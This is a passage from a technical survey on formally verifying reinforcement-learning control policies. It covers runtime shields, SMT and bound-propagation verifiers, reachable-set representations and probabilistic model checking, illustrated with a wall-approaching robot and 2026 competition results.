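1. Is training itself hazardous? If the policy learns on a physical machine near people or expensive equipment, it needs a shield or a watchdog from the first episode. If it learns in a simulator, all four positions remain open.
2. Is an environment model available? Without one, a gate or a training loop is limited to input-output properties, and a shield to simple limits on the command, such as a maximum speed.
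3. How large is the network? Gates suit small and medium-sized policies. In 2021 Amir and colleagues considered industrial networks with millions of parameters out of reach, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still see severe problems of scale in verifying large general-purpose models directly. They recommend surrounding such a model with a monitor and a verified safe controller.
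4. How fast is the control loop? The slowest possible check, not the average one, has to fit into a single step. If it doesn't, the engineer can precompute more, use a coarser model, or go back to a gate.
5. Does a safe fallback exist? A ground vehicle can usually brake to a standstill, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A watchdog without a backup has nothing to switch to. A shield without one needs a proof that it will never run out of acceptable actions.

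For example, a warehouse robot that steers by camera and shares the floor with people can start training in simulation, but the final stage of training happens in the real building and is hazardous. A model is available because the robot's braking is well known and people walk at limited speeds. The network processes images and is probably too large for a gate. The robot makes ten decisions a second, which leaves time for a modest calculation before each one, and braking is a natural fallback.

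These answers suggest using a shield that brakes unless it can verify that continuing is safe, during both training and deployment. Suppose the robot drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, and may meet a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. If the shield allows one more step at full speed, the robot covers 0.15 metres in that step and another 0.75 while braking. This takes 1.1 seconds, in which the person covers 1.76 metres. The shield must therefore prevent another step at full speed if anyone is within 2.66 metres. This guarantees only passive safety, and only if a sensor reliably detects people at that range. The robot will also hardly move in a crowded aisle, so the engineer may want to lower its top speed, which shortens the required distance.

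Training a network congestion controller such as Aurora is harmless because it takes place in a simulator with one sender, one receiver and one link, as *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes. Nobody has an accurate model of the Internet, but a very loose one was enough for the verification in that paper. In this model, each new input keeps most of the recent history and adds one new set of statistics. The networks were of moderate size, within reach of existing verifiers. The controller can fall back on a conventional algorithm such as TCP Cubic, but the usual harm is a slow connection, so the case for a permanent guard is weaker.

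A gate is the natural first choice here. If the policy keeps failing, the second choice is to put the verifier in the training loop. One fault to look for appeared in Orca, another learned congestion controller. When Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to its delay measurements, it kept sending little data even though the link had spare capacity. A gate can test for this fault by comparing the network's outputs over a whole range of slightly different inputs, but a shield that checks one input and one action at a time can't, unless it also analyses the network.

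Other requirements are easy to enforce at run time. For example, Yang and colleagues require that the controller not send more when the queueing delay has been high for some time, which a shield can test with two comparisons. If the operator later lets the controller keep learning from live traffic, the shield's rule would remain in force after every update, whereas the gate's check would have to be rerun each time. Falling back is also simple with Orca, which multiplies the amount of data that TCP Cubic would allow in transit by 2²ᵃ, where the neural network outputs a between −1 and 1. A watchdog could restore plain TCP Cubic by setting a to 0.

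## Verifying single decisions of a trained network

A verifier that works as a gate or inside the training loop has to analyse the network itself. The simplest way to do this is *single-decision verification*, which checks an input-output property without modelling what happens after the action. Marzari and colleagues consider this the most mature part of the field because tools for other neural networks also work on policies.

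For the robot at the wall, the property to verify is that the command u = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1) is at most 1 metre for every distance d from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. A verifier cannot try these distances one by one because there are infinitely many. But as long as each ReLU unit stays in either its flat part or its rising part, the output is a linear function of the input, which is easy to check over a whole range.

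### Exact search

A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) looks for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. Writing h₁ and h₂ for the outputs of the two hidden units, the query asks for a distance with

0.5 ≤ d ≤ 1.5, u = h₁ − h₂, u > 1.

Each ReLU adds an "or". For the second unit, either d − 1 ≤ 0 and h₂ = 0, or d − 1 ≥ 0 and h₂ = d − 1. The first unit needs no such choice, because d is positive throughout the range and so h₁ = d. That leaves two cases:

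- If d ≤ 1, then u = d, which is not greater than 1.
- If d ≥ 1, then u = d − (d − 1) = 1, which is not greater than 1 either.

The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the property holds at every distance in the range. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is a solver of this kind. NeuralSAT also records why a combination of cases failed, so it can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

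A *mixed-integer* encoding replaces the "or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ m·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. An optimiser can then look for the largest possible u, which is exactly 1 for the robot. This maximum also shows that the policy has no margin.

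### Interval and linear bounds

A verifier can also pass the whole range of inputs through the network at once instead of working through cases. With plain intervals, h₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The input to the second unit lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h₂ lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the intervals puts u between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. This range crosses the 1-metre limit, so the verifier raises a false alarm. The upper bound combines the largest h₁, which occurs at 1.5 metres, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only at 1 metre or less.

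Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by keeping track of how each quantity depends on d. The first unit gives h₁ = d exactly. The second unit bends inside the range, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line joins the end points of the curve, and the lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1:

α(d − 1) ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5d − 0.25.

Substituting these into u = d − h₂ gives

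0.5d + 0.25 ≤ u ≤ d − α(d − 1).

The left side is never below 0.5. With α = 0, the right side is d, which can be as large as 1.5, so it proves nothing new. With α = 1, the right side is exactly 1, which proves the property. The tool α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, searches for good slopes automatically. In a large network, though, the slack in the enclosures of many units adds up, and even the best slopes may leave the bounds too loose.

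A further difficulty with policies that score several actions is that the score intervals can overlap even when one action always scores higher. Suppose the score for "left" is always 0.1 higher than the score for "right", and the scores range over [0.1, 1.1] and [0, 1]. The policy never turns right, but comparing the two intervals cannot prove this. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), cut the inputs into pieces small enough that the intervals no longer overlap. Another solution is to add a final layer that subtracts one score from the other. Linear bounds on the difference can then give 0.1 directly.

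### Branch-and-bound

*Branch-and-bound* combines the two approaches. The verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. If they don't, it splits the problem into parts and computes tighter bounds for each. Splitting the robot's range at d = 1 removes the bend from both halves. In the left half u = d, which covers [0.5, 1], and in the right half the linear expressions cancel to u = 1, so the exact range over both halves is [0.5, 1].

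Plain intervals never achieve this, however often the verifier splits. On a piece of width w to the right of d = 1, they give an upper bound of 1 + w, which is always above the limit. If the limit were 1.01 metres, pieces one centimetre wide would be enough. A property with a small margin therefore takes more computation to prove, so engineers should allow some slack in the limit where they can. Corsi and colleagues' tool, ProVe, uses plain intervals and stops splitting at a minimum width, which can match the precision of the robot's sensor.

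A verifier can also split on a ReLU unit, treating its flat and rising parts as separate cases. There are finitely many cases, so the search is complete if the verifier solves the linear problem in each one exactly. Splitting on inputs works well for policies with few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a tiny colour image gives 2³⁰⁷². The tool PyRAT therefore splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLU units for large ones.

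### NP-hardness in practice

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 competition shows why. Each of its networks encodes a logic problem, which is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each input represents one variable. One output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and the other is positive if any input is not 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such problem quickly, which no known method can do.

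But this result concerns the worst case. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of flat and rising parts, about 10⁹⁰, but a verifier can rule out large groups of them at once because many units, like the robot's first one, never bend within the range in question. Early attempts to verify the standard ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

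The time a query takes therefore depends on more than the size of the network. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units bend within the range. The tool NNV settled fewer than half of the competition's 120 Relusplitter queries, although the two best tools settled all of them. The engineer has to set a time limit and accept that some queries will return "unknown". Tightening the input set or retraining the policy may then help more than a faster computer.

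### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A counterexample identifies one input in X for which the network's output is unsafe. Knowing the set of all such inputs is more useful for repairing a policy. Computing this set is called *enumeration*, or preimage analysis.

Suppose the robot must never command more than 0.8 metres when it is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the wall. The policy violates this limit at every distance above 0.8 metres. A verifier that repeatedly halves the range first finds that every distance from 1 to 1.5 metres is unsafe, then that every distance from 0.5 to 0.75 is safe. Another split shows that distances from 0.875 to 1 are also unsafe, which leaves only 0.75 to 0.875 undecided. The unsafe share of the range is therefore between 62.5% and 75%, and the true figure is 70%.

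Enumerating the unsafe region exactly takes moments with one input, but with many inputs the region's boundary can break up into a huge number of pieces. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, rather than just deciding whether one exists. Marzari and colleagues report that exact methods often run out of memory on larger networks.

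Approximate methods avoid this by leaving part of the region unmapped or by accepting a small chance of error. PREMAP uses linear bounds to compute regions that lie inside or around the unsafe set. The probabilistic methods ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe rely partly on sampling. Suppose, for example, that a program draws 1,400 random points from a box and finds that all are unsafe. If 0.5% or more of the box were safe, the chance of this result would be at most 0.995¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. The program can therefore mark the box as almost entirely unsafe with high confidence, whatever the size of the network. A map with thousands of boxes needs a stricter test for each one, because small chances of error add up.

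On the collision-avoidance task VCAS, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds and RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds. The survey compares the approximate methods on this task and three others: CartPole, LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and Dubins rejoin (bringing an aircraft back into formation). Each table cell shows the share of the unsafe region covered, the approximation error and the running time.

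| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

The probabilistic methods are faster on every task, though neither is consistently better than the other. Marzari helped develop both, so an independent comparison would be useful. For safety, coverage matters more than the small errors. If a map covers only 90% of the unsafe region, an engineer cannot treat everything outside the map as safe. That would require an over-approximation of the unsafe region. Methods such as INVPROP compute one, but they do not yet scale well to large policies. An incomplete map is still good enough for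 choosing where to collect more training data.

The survey also compares tools that only give a verdict, using queries about sensor noise on small fully connected policies. Many of these tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ on the reinforcement learning tasks, where those based on bound propagation outperform exact solvers as the number of queries grows. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl are the most promising.

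### The violation rate

The size of the unsafe region can also be used to compare policies. Corsi and colleagues introduced the *violation rate*, the share of the input set in which a policy violates a property. They wrote two rules for aircraft collision avoidance: never turn left if an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right if one is close on the right. They then selected six networks that had all reached the maximum reward but had violation rates ranging from about 5% to 50%.

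As the violation rate fell from 50% to 5%, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.21% to 0.72%. A network that satisfied all 15 of the standard ACAS properties had a rate of 0.56%, hardly better than the best of the six. The team estimated these rates by comparing each network's advice with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations, not by simulating flights. The result still shows that networks with equal rewards can differ greatly in safety. In the team's robot experiments, safety declined late in training because the agents learned shorter and riskier paths.

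The violation rate gives all inputs equal weight, but a running policy may spend most of its time in a small part of the range. The rate can therefore be lower than the probability of failure, although Corsi and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. They support this with a plot from CartPole, in which the violations lie in states that the policy rarely visits. The robot's original policy, however, risks a collision only at distances below 1.1 metres, which are 11% of the range from 0 to 10, and it brings the robot into that zone on every run.

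### Early results on real controllers

In 2019, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. They believed it was the first framework for formally verifying deep reinforcement learning. Verily used Marabou to check three published systems: DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster; Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video; and Custard, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet.

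The DeepRM tests used a cluster with 10 units each of processor and memory. Small jobs needed one unit of each for one time step, and large jobs needed the whole cluster for 20 time steps. The network passed only one of four tests, always starting the job when the cluster was idle and a single large job was waiting. When the cluster was half full and five small jobs were waiting, it sometimes started none. When the cluster was full, it sometimes tried to start a job, whether the waiting jobs were small or large.

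Each query took only a few seconds on average. The results also exposed a weakness in DeepRM's design, which is that changing inputs that exist only to help people visualise the cluster could trigger a bad decision, even when the new values described the same state.

Pensieve failed both of its tests. It did not always choose high resolution for the last piece of a video when the connection was fast and plenty of video was already stored. It also did not always choose low resolution when the connection was slow and almost no video was stored. In 55 of the counterexamples to the first test, it chose the lowest resolution.

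These queries were harder to write because each download time in the input, multiplied by its download speed, must equal the size of the piece of video. Marabou could not express a product of two variables, so the team fixed the download times at 160 settings and ran a query for each, which took about 100 minutes per property. This was enough to find failures but could not have proved the property for all download times.

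Custard passed its one test, which checked whether it could get stuck at a low sending rate on an otherwise unused link. Checking a single decision is enough, because if the recent history is constant and the network decides to change nothing, the next input and decision will be the same as the last. Verily showed in about a minute that no such input exists. However, the proof applies to a ReLU network that the team trained as a substitute, because Marabou did not support the smooth activation function in Custard's original network.

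*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) developed this work into a tool called whiRL, which can also check several decisions in a row. Three of DeepRM's four properties again failed on a single decision, and so did one property of Aurora, the congestion controller. That property requires Aurora to slow down whenever a link has little delay but has lost at least half of its packets in every recent interval. whiRL found such a history for which Aurora kept its rate unchanged.

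This study used variants of the DeepRM and Aurora networks that the team had trained to suit the verifier. Both teams warn that some of the real systems have hand-written rules that override bad decisions. The counterexamples are inputs that the designers' rules allow, but nobody observed them in service.

The networks were tiny by current standards. Eliyahu and colleagues list 20 neurons for DeepRM, 48 for Aurora and 384 for Pensieve. Today's tools can verify far larger networks that do the same kind of work. The 2026 competition included 194 queries about networks for computer systems, some of which choose video resolutions as Pensieve does. These networks have 33,000 to 37 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN verified all 194 queries. It also supports the smooth activation functions that the earlier teams had to retrain their networks to avoid. However, the benchmark's designers simplified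 the original applications to make them verifiable.

### Tools and network sizes in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight participating teams. The 2026 edition compared 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won narrowly ahead of Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers on the main set of problems.

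The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million in VGGNet-16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about VGGNet-16, so having millions of parameters no longer prevents verification on its own, as it did for Amir and colleagues in 2021. But these queries concern small changes to particular images. The same tool settled only 38 of another 60 queries about image classifiers, many of them chosen by the organisers for their difficulty. A large policy may therefore pass a check for slight sensor noise in one situation, while a rule that covers every situation remains too hard to verify.

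None of the competition's 30 benchmarks is labelled as reinforcement learning, but several involve control. In one, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A second network, attached to the first, generates these images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier then searches over four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and α,β-CROWN settled all 60 queries. This is a promising way to verify policies that use cameras, but the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, which may not include images of real fog.

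### Recurrent and transformer policies

Most of these results concern *feedforward* networks, whose output depends only on the current input. A *recurrent* policy also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. The same observation can therefore lead to a safe decision after one history and an unsafe decision after another. Tools such as PyRAT and NNV can process recurrent layers, but the engineer has to specify which hidden states to check.

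Checking every hidden state within some range is sound if the range contains all the states that can occur, but it causes false alarms. If the robot stores 0 before it sounds its horn and 1 afterward, the verifier may report a violation at 0.5, which no history can produce. In a real policy, the possible hidden states form a complicated set that depends on the policy, and nobody has an efficient way to compute it exactly.

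*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a statistical alternative called RNN-ProVe. It trains a classifier to recognise plausible hidden states, based on the histories the policy produced during training, then samples from those states to estimate how often the policy violates the property. This estimate is more informative than one that includes impossible hidden states, but it relies on the classifier and on deployment resembling training, and it does not prove that no violation exists.

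*Transformers*, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to verify. They weigh different parts of the input against each other using an operation called attention, which is not made up of straight pieces as a ReLU network is. A transformer policy may also take in a history of varying length, so a proof for ten past observations does not cover eleven. Marzari and colleagues consider verifying such policies an open problem.

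The competition shows roughly what verifiers can prove about a single decision. One benchmark tests whether very slight changes to an image can alter the output of two image classifiers, which have two or three transformer layers and at most 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries, with a limit of 100 seconds for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly declared everything safe could also have received full marks.

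## Verifying the policy and its environment over a fixed number of steps

Closed-loop verification combines the policy with the environment model and tracks where the policy's actions take the system over a chosen number of steps. Single-decision verification doesn't cover this. It can show that the trained robot never commands a move of more than 1 metre, but the robot can still hit the wall.

### The reachable-set recursion

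The *reachable set* Rₜ contains every state the system can be in after t steps. Write π for the policy and F(x, u, w) for the environment model, which gives the next state from the current state x, the action u and the disturbance w. If W is the set of possible disturbances, each reachable set follows from the one before:

Rₜ₊₁ = { F(x, π(x), w) : x in Rₜ, w in W }.

The policy is safe for n steps if none of the sets R₀ to Rₙ contains an unsafe state. As with a network's outputs, the verifier usually works with over-approximations of these sets:

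1. Enclose the starting states in a set of simple shape.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using the methods of single-decision verification.
3. Push the states and actions through the environment model, allowing for every disturbance, to obtain a set that contains all possible next states.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states. If it does, stop and either look for a real counterexample or repeat the calculation more precisely.
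5. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set, until n steps are complete.

A real machine also moves between decisions. A typical controller reads the sensors every tenth of a second and holds its command until the next reading. For such a system, step 3 has to enclose every state the machine passes through between readings, since a car could hit an obstacle in that interval.

Suppose the robot starts between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the wall. The trained network commands a move of min(d, 1), so before any drift the robot ends at 0 if it started within a metre of the wall and at d − 1 otherwise. These positions span [0, 0.5], and drift of up to 0.1 either way widens the range to [−0.1, 0.6]. This set is exact, so the robot really can collide with the wall, for example by starting at 1 metre and drifting 0.1 towards it.

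Lowering the bias of the network's output by 0.1 corrects the fault. The new policy is

u = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1) − 0.1,

which equals min(d, 1) − 0.1 for every d at or above 0. The next set is now [0, 0.7], which is safe. The one after that is [0, 0.2], and so is every later one. A set that leads only back into itself is the starting point for proofs without a time limit, but the verifier has to compute the sets precisely enough to find it.

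### How errors accumulate

Plain intervals are too imprecise to verify the corrected policy. They put u between −0.1 and 1.4, so the computed range for the next distance runs from 0.5 − 1.4 − 0.1 = −1.0 to 1.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.7. The verifier therefore reports a possible collision one metre past the wall. This is a false alarm because the lower end combines a start at 0.5 metres with a command of 1.4 metres, but the policy commands only 0.4 metres from that start.

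Analyzing the network alone more precisely does not solve the problem. Even with the exact range of commands over these starting distances, [0.4, 0.9], the next set would be [−0.5, 1.2]. The remaining error arises because the calculation pairs every state with every action, although under the policy the action depends on the state.

The error then carries over into the next step. Plain intervals give [−2.7, 2.6] after two steps and [−5.3, 4.4] after three. Their width grows from 1 metre at the start to 2.7, 5.3 and 9.7, roughly doubling each time, while the true set shrinks to a width of 0.7 and then 0.2. Marzari and colleagues note that methods based on linear approximations also lose precision as the number of steps grows.

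In systems with several state variables, enclosing the reachable states in boxes adds further error. If the dynamics rotate a square set by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. A verifier that draws a new box after every such rotation doubles the area each time, even if the network contributes no error.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

The remedy is a set representation that records how quantities depend on each other. Write the robot's starting distance as d = 1 + 0.5z, where z can be anything from −1 to 1. The first hidden unit outputs d itself, so if h₂ is the output of the second, the command is u = d − h₂ − 0.1. The next distance is then

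d − u + w = h₂ + 0.1 + w.

The two occurrences of d cancel, which they cannot do once the verifier has replaced each quantity with an interval. Only h₂ = ReLU(0.5z) is still difficult to describe, because it bends in the middle of the range.

A *zonotope* describes every quantity as a centre plus fixed multiples of shared variables such as z. It encloses the bend between two parallel lines, with a new variable e for the gap between them:

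h₂ = 0.125 + 0.25z + 0.125e, with e between −1 and 1.

A *Taylor model* uses a polynomial and adds an interval that covers the approximation error. With a polynomial of degree 2,

h₂ = 0.25z + 0.25z² + r, with r between 0 and 0.0625.

A *star set* is like a zonotope whose variables must also satisfy linear constraints. At the bend, z = 0, the verifier can split a star into two, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0, each representing its half exactly.

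| Representation | What it records | Next set for the corrected robot | After splitting the start at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Limits on each quantity separately | [−1.0, 1.7] | [−0.5, 1.2] |
| Zonotope | Linear dependence on shared variables | [−0.25, 0.7] | [0, 0.7] |
| Taylor model, degree 2 | Polynomial dependence plus an error interval | [−0.0625, 0.7625] | [0, 0.7] |
| Star set, exact method | Linear dependence with constraints | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.7] |

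The zonotope reduces the false alarm from a metre to 25 centimetres, and the Taylor model reduces it to about 6 centimetres, but neither proves the property without a split. This policy has no safety margin because the worst drift just brings the robot into contact with the wall, so any error on that side causes a false alarm.

More detailed representations take more computation. Each network unit that bends within its input range can add a variable to the zonotope at every step, so over a long run a tool has to merge variables, which adds some error. Taylor models suit environments with nonlinear equations, but their polynomials grow quickly with the degree and the number of variables. The number of exact star sets also grows, because each bend can split a star in two.

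### An emergency brake in 2019

An early study of a learned braking system showed how much the link between states and actions matters. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a policy in a driving simulator to stop a car before a stationary obstacle. The policy network, which had hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units, took the distance and speed as inputs and set the brake 15 times a second. A second network of 80 neurons converted the brake command and speed into a deceleration. The verifier therefore had to track which brake commands went with which speeds.

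Earlier methods based on intervals or polyhedra could not track that relationship, and their sets became uselessly large after two steps. Tran and colleagues' tool, NNV, used star sets instead. Over 50 steps, its exact method took 831 seconds. A faster method took 104 seconds by enclosing all the stars in a single box at the end of each step, and its error stayed close to zero for the first 45 steps. The box discards the relationship between distance and speed from one step to the next, but within a step the stars still match each command to the states that produce it.

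NNV proved that throughout the first 60 steps, or four seconds, the car would have enough time left to avoid a collision by braking fully. The proof holds for starting distances of 97 to 97.5 metres and starting speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. In a simulated run from a similar start, the car took 128 steps to stop, so the proof covers less than half of such a run.

The team also raised the starting speed until the proof failed, to find the highest speed that NNV could certify at each distance. The limit was 26 metres per second at 90 to 100 metres from the obstacle, but only 4 metres per second at 10 to 20 metres. By the team's formula, a car braking fully from 15 metres per second stops within 9 metres. NNV's verdict of "uncertain" could mean either that the policy brakes too gently at short range or that the verifier was too coarse to show that it brakes hard enough.

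The same ambiguity appeared in a second experiment, on cruise controllers trained to imitate a conventional one. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controller has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. NNV certified a controller with five layers of 20 neurons for all ten ranges of starting position, but it certified one with ten layers for only five of those ranges. Random simulations found no violation in the other five, so the larger controller may have been just as safe but harder to verify.

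### What the tools could verify in 2026

NNV took about 51 minutes in total to verify the five-layer cruise controller. In 2026, four tools took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to verify a controller of the same size in the same scenario. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) reports these later results, which come from an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers held by the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). Differences between the computers account for only a small part of the thousandfold speed-up.

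The tools use different representations. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow nonlinear dependence on the shared variables. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network with the methods behind α,β-CROWN and combines them with Taylor models of the environment. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the environment. immrax uses intervals or polytopes (sets with flat sides).

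The table shows six of the problems, with the number of control steps and the time each tool took to prove the property. A dash means there is no reported proof for the full set of starting states, either because the tool failed or because nobody tried it.

| Problem | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
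| Robot navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 32.6 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 30 | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| CartPole | 500 | – | – | – | – |

In the navigation problem, a robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Reinforcement learning produced two controllers for this task, a standard one and a robust one. For the robust controller, the learning algorithm updated the weights using whole sets of inputs rather than single points. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 640 pieces to verify the standard controller and 25 to verify the robust one. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, so the difference in verification time is due to their weights. How a policy is trained can therefore determine whether it can be verified.

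The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which are uncertain at the start. CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed each uncertain variable's range to a hundredth of its original width.

CartPole has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and must hold the pole almost still from the eighth to the tenth second. Verifying this takes 500 steps, and each one can add error. CORA verified the controller only after narrowing every starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

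No tool has solved the docking problem, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers one spacecraft towards another under a speed limit that falls as they get closer. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows very rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit's nonlinear formula. The starting states probably add to the difficulty. At the most extreme one, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-approximation can exceed the limit. JuliaReach did find a proof with the starting speeds halved, which widens that gap to about 0.2 metres per second.

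A proof also depends on when the controller acts. In the competition's problems, the controller holds each command until its next reading, whereas immrax models it as reacting continuously. The other three tools proved that the network brings a single pendulum into its target range within half a second and keeps it there, but with continuous feedback the same network misses that deadline.

The tools could also show that some properties were false. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA computes a reachable set around that run, because rounding errors in the simulation could produce a violation that does not occur in the model.

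Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open problem, and the competition only partly addresses it. Its networks have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, whereas tools that verify single decisions handle networks with millions of parameters. The organisers reused all 12 problems from 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones as before.

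### Bounding the actions but not the trajectory

Some studies use the same set representations for a narrower purpose. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied POLAR, which passes Taylor models through a network, to policies that steer a wheeled robot between obstacles. The calculation bounds the policy's outputs under sensor error, but not the robot's trajectory.

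For a given state, POLAR computes guaranteed bounds on the speeds and turning rates the policy could command if each input were wrong by up to 0.01. The team then simulated the robot's motion until the next decision under nine commands (every combination of the lowest, middle and highest speed and turning rate) and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. He and colleagues state that this collision check is a sampled test and not a proof of closed-loop safety. The team kept the networks small, with hidden layers of 26 units, so that POLAR could handle them. On these networks, each state took 2.5 seconds and a whole run took almost four minutes.

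The team's own policy, VIA, learned to limit the average number of steps it spent too close to an obstacle in its worst 10% of episodes. The table compares VIA with three of the six baselines. The safety rate is the share of visited states that passed the check.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO (limits average cost) | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
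| TD3 (no safety constraint) | 76.7% | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian (limits average cost) | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |

He and colleagues point out that RCPO had the lowest average cost but a lower safety rate than VIA, so the check measures something that average cost does not. But the safety rate predicts collisions poorly. TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO and still had a higher safety rate. When they ran VIA on a physical robot for 500 trials, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8%, while the safety rate went from 99.1% to 99.2%. Even in the runs that ended in a collision, more than 90% of VIA's states passed the check. Checking one step at a time can miss such failures, whereas a reachable set over many steps would include them.

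### Random environments and random policies

Reachable sets treat every possible disturbance alike, so they cannot give a probability of failure. *Probabilistic model checking* computes one from the Markov chain that the policy induces. If the policy chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and that action leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

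P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · P(s, a, s′).

Gross and Spieker illustrate this with a policy that chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while "down" leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

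The probability pₖ(s) of failing within k steps from state s then follows from a second recursion. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise,

pₖ(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′.

For the robot with random drift and the original policy, this gives the 9.6% risk over ten steps calculated earlier.

Gross and Spieker's method needs only the policy's action probabilities in each state, so it works with a network of any size. They compared it with a shortcut that follows only the most likely action in each state. In Crazy Climber, a game in which a climber has to avoid falling objects, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the true probability for the policy was 1. As with the robot's random drift, a small risk at each step can become a certainty when there is no time limit. The shortcut's result therefore applies only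 if the deployed policy also always takes its most likely action.

In Avoidance, where an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles, the full calculation took 1,325 seconds and produced a chain with 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. The shortcut took 1.5 seconds, with 625 states, and gave the same collision probability of 0.84 over 100 steps. Almost all of the time went into building the chain, and the model checker Storm then computed the probability quickly.

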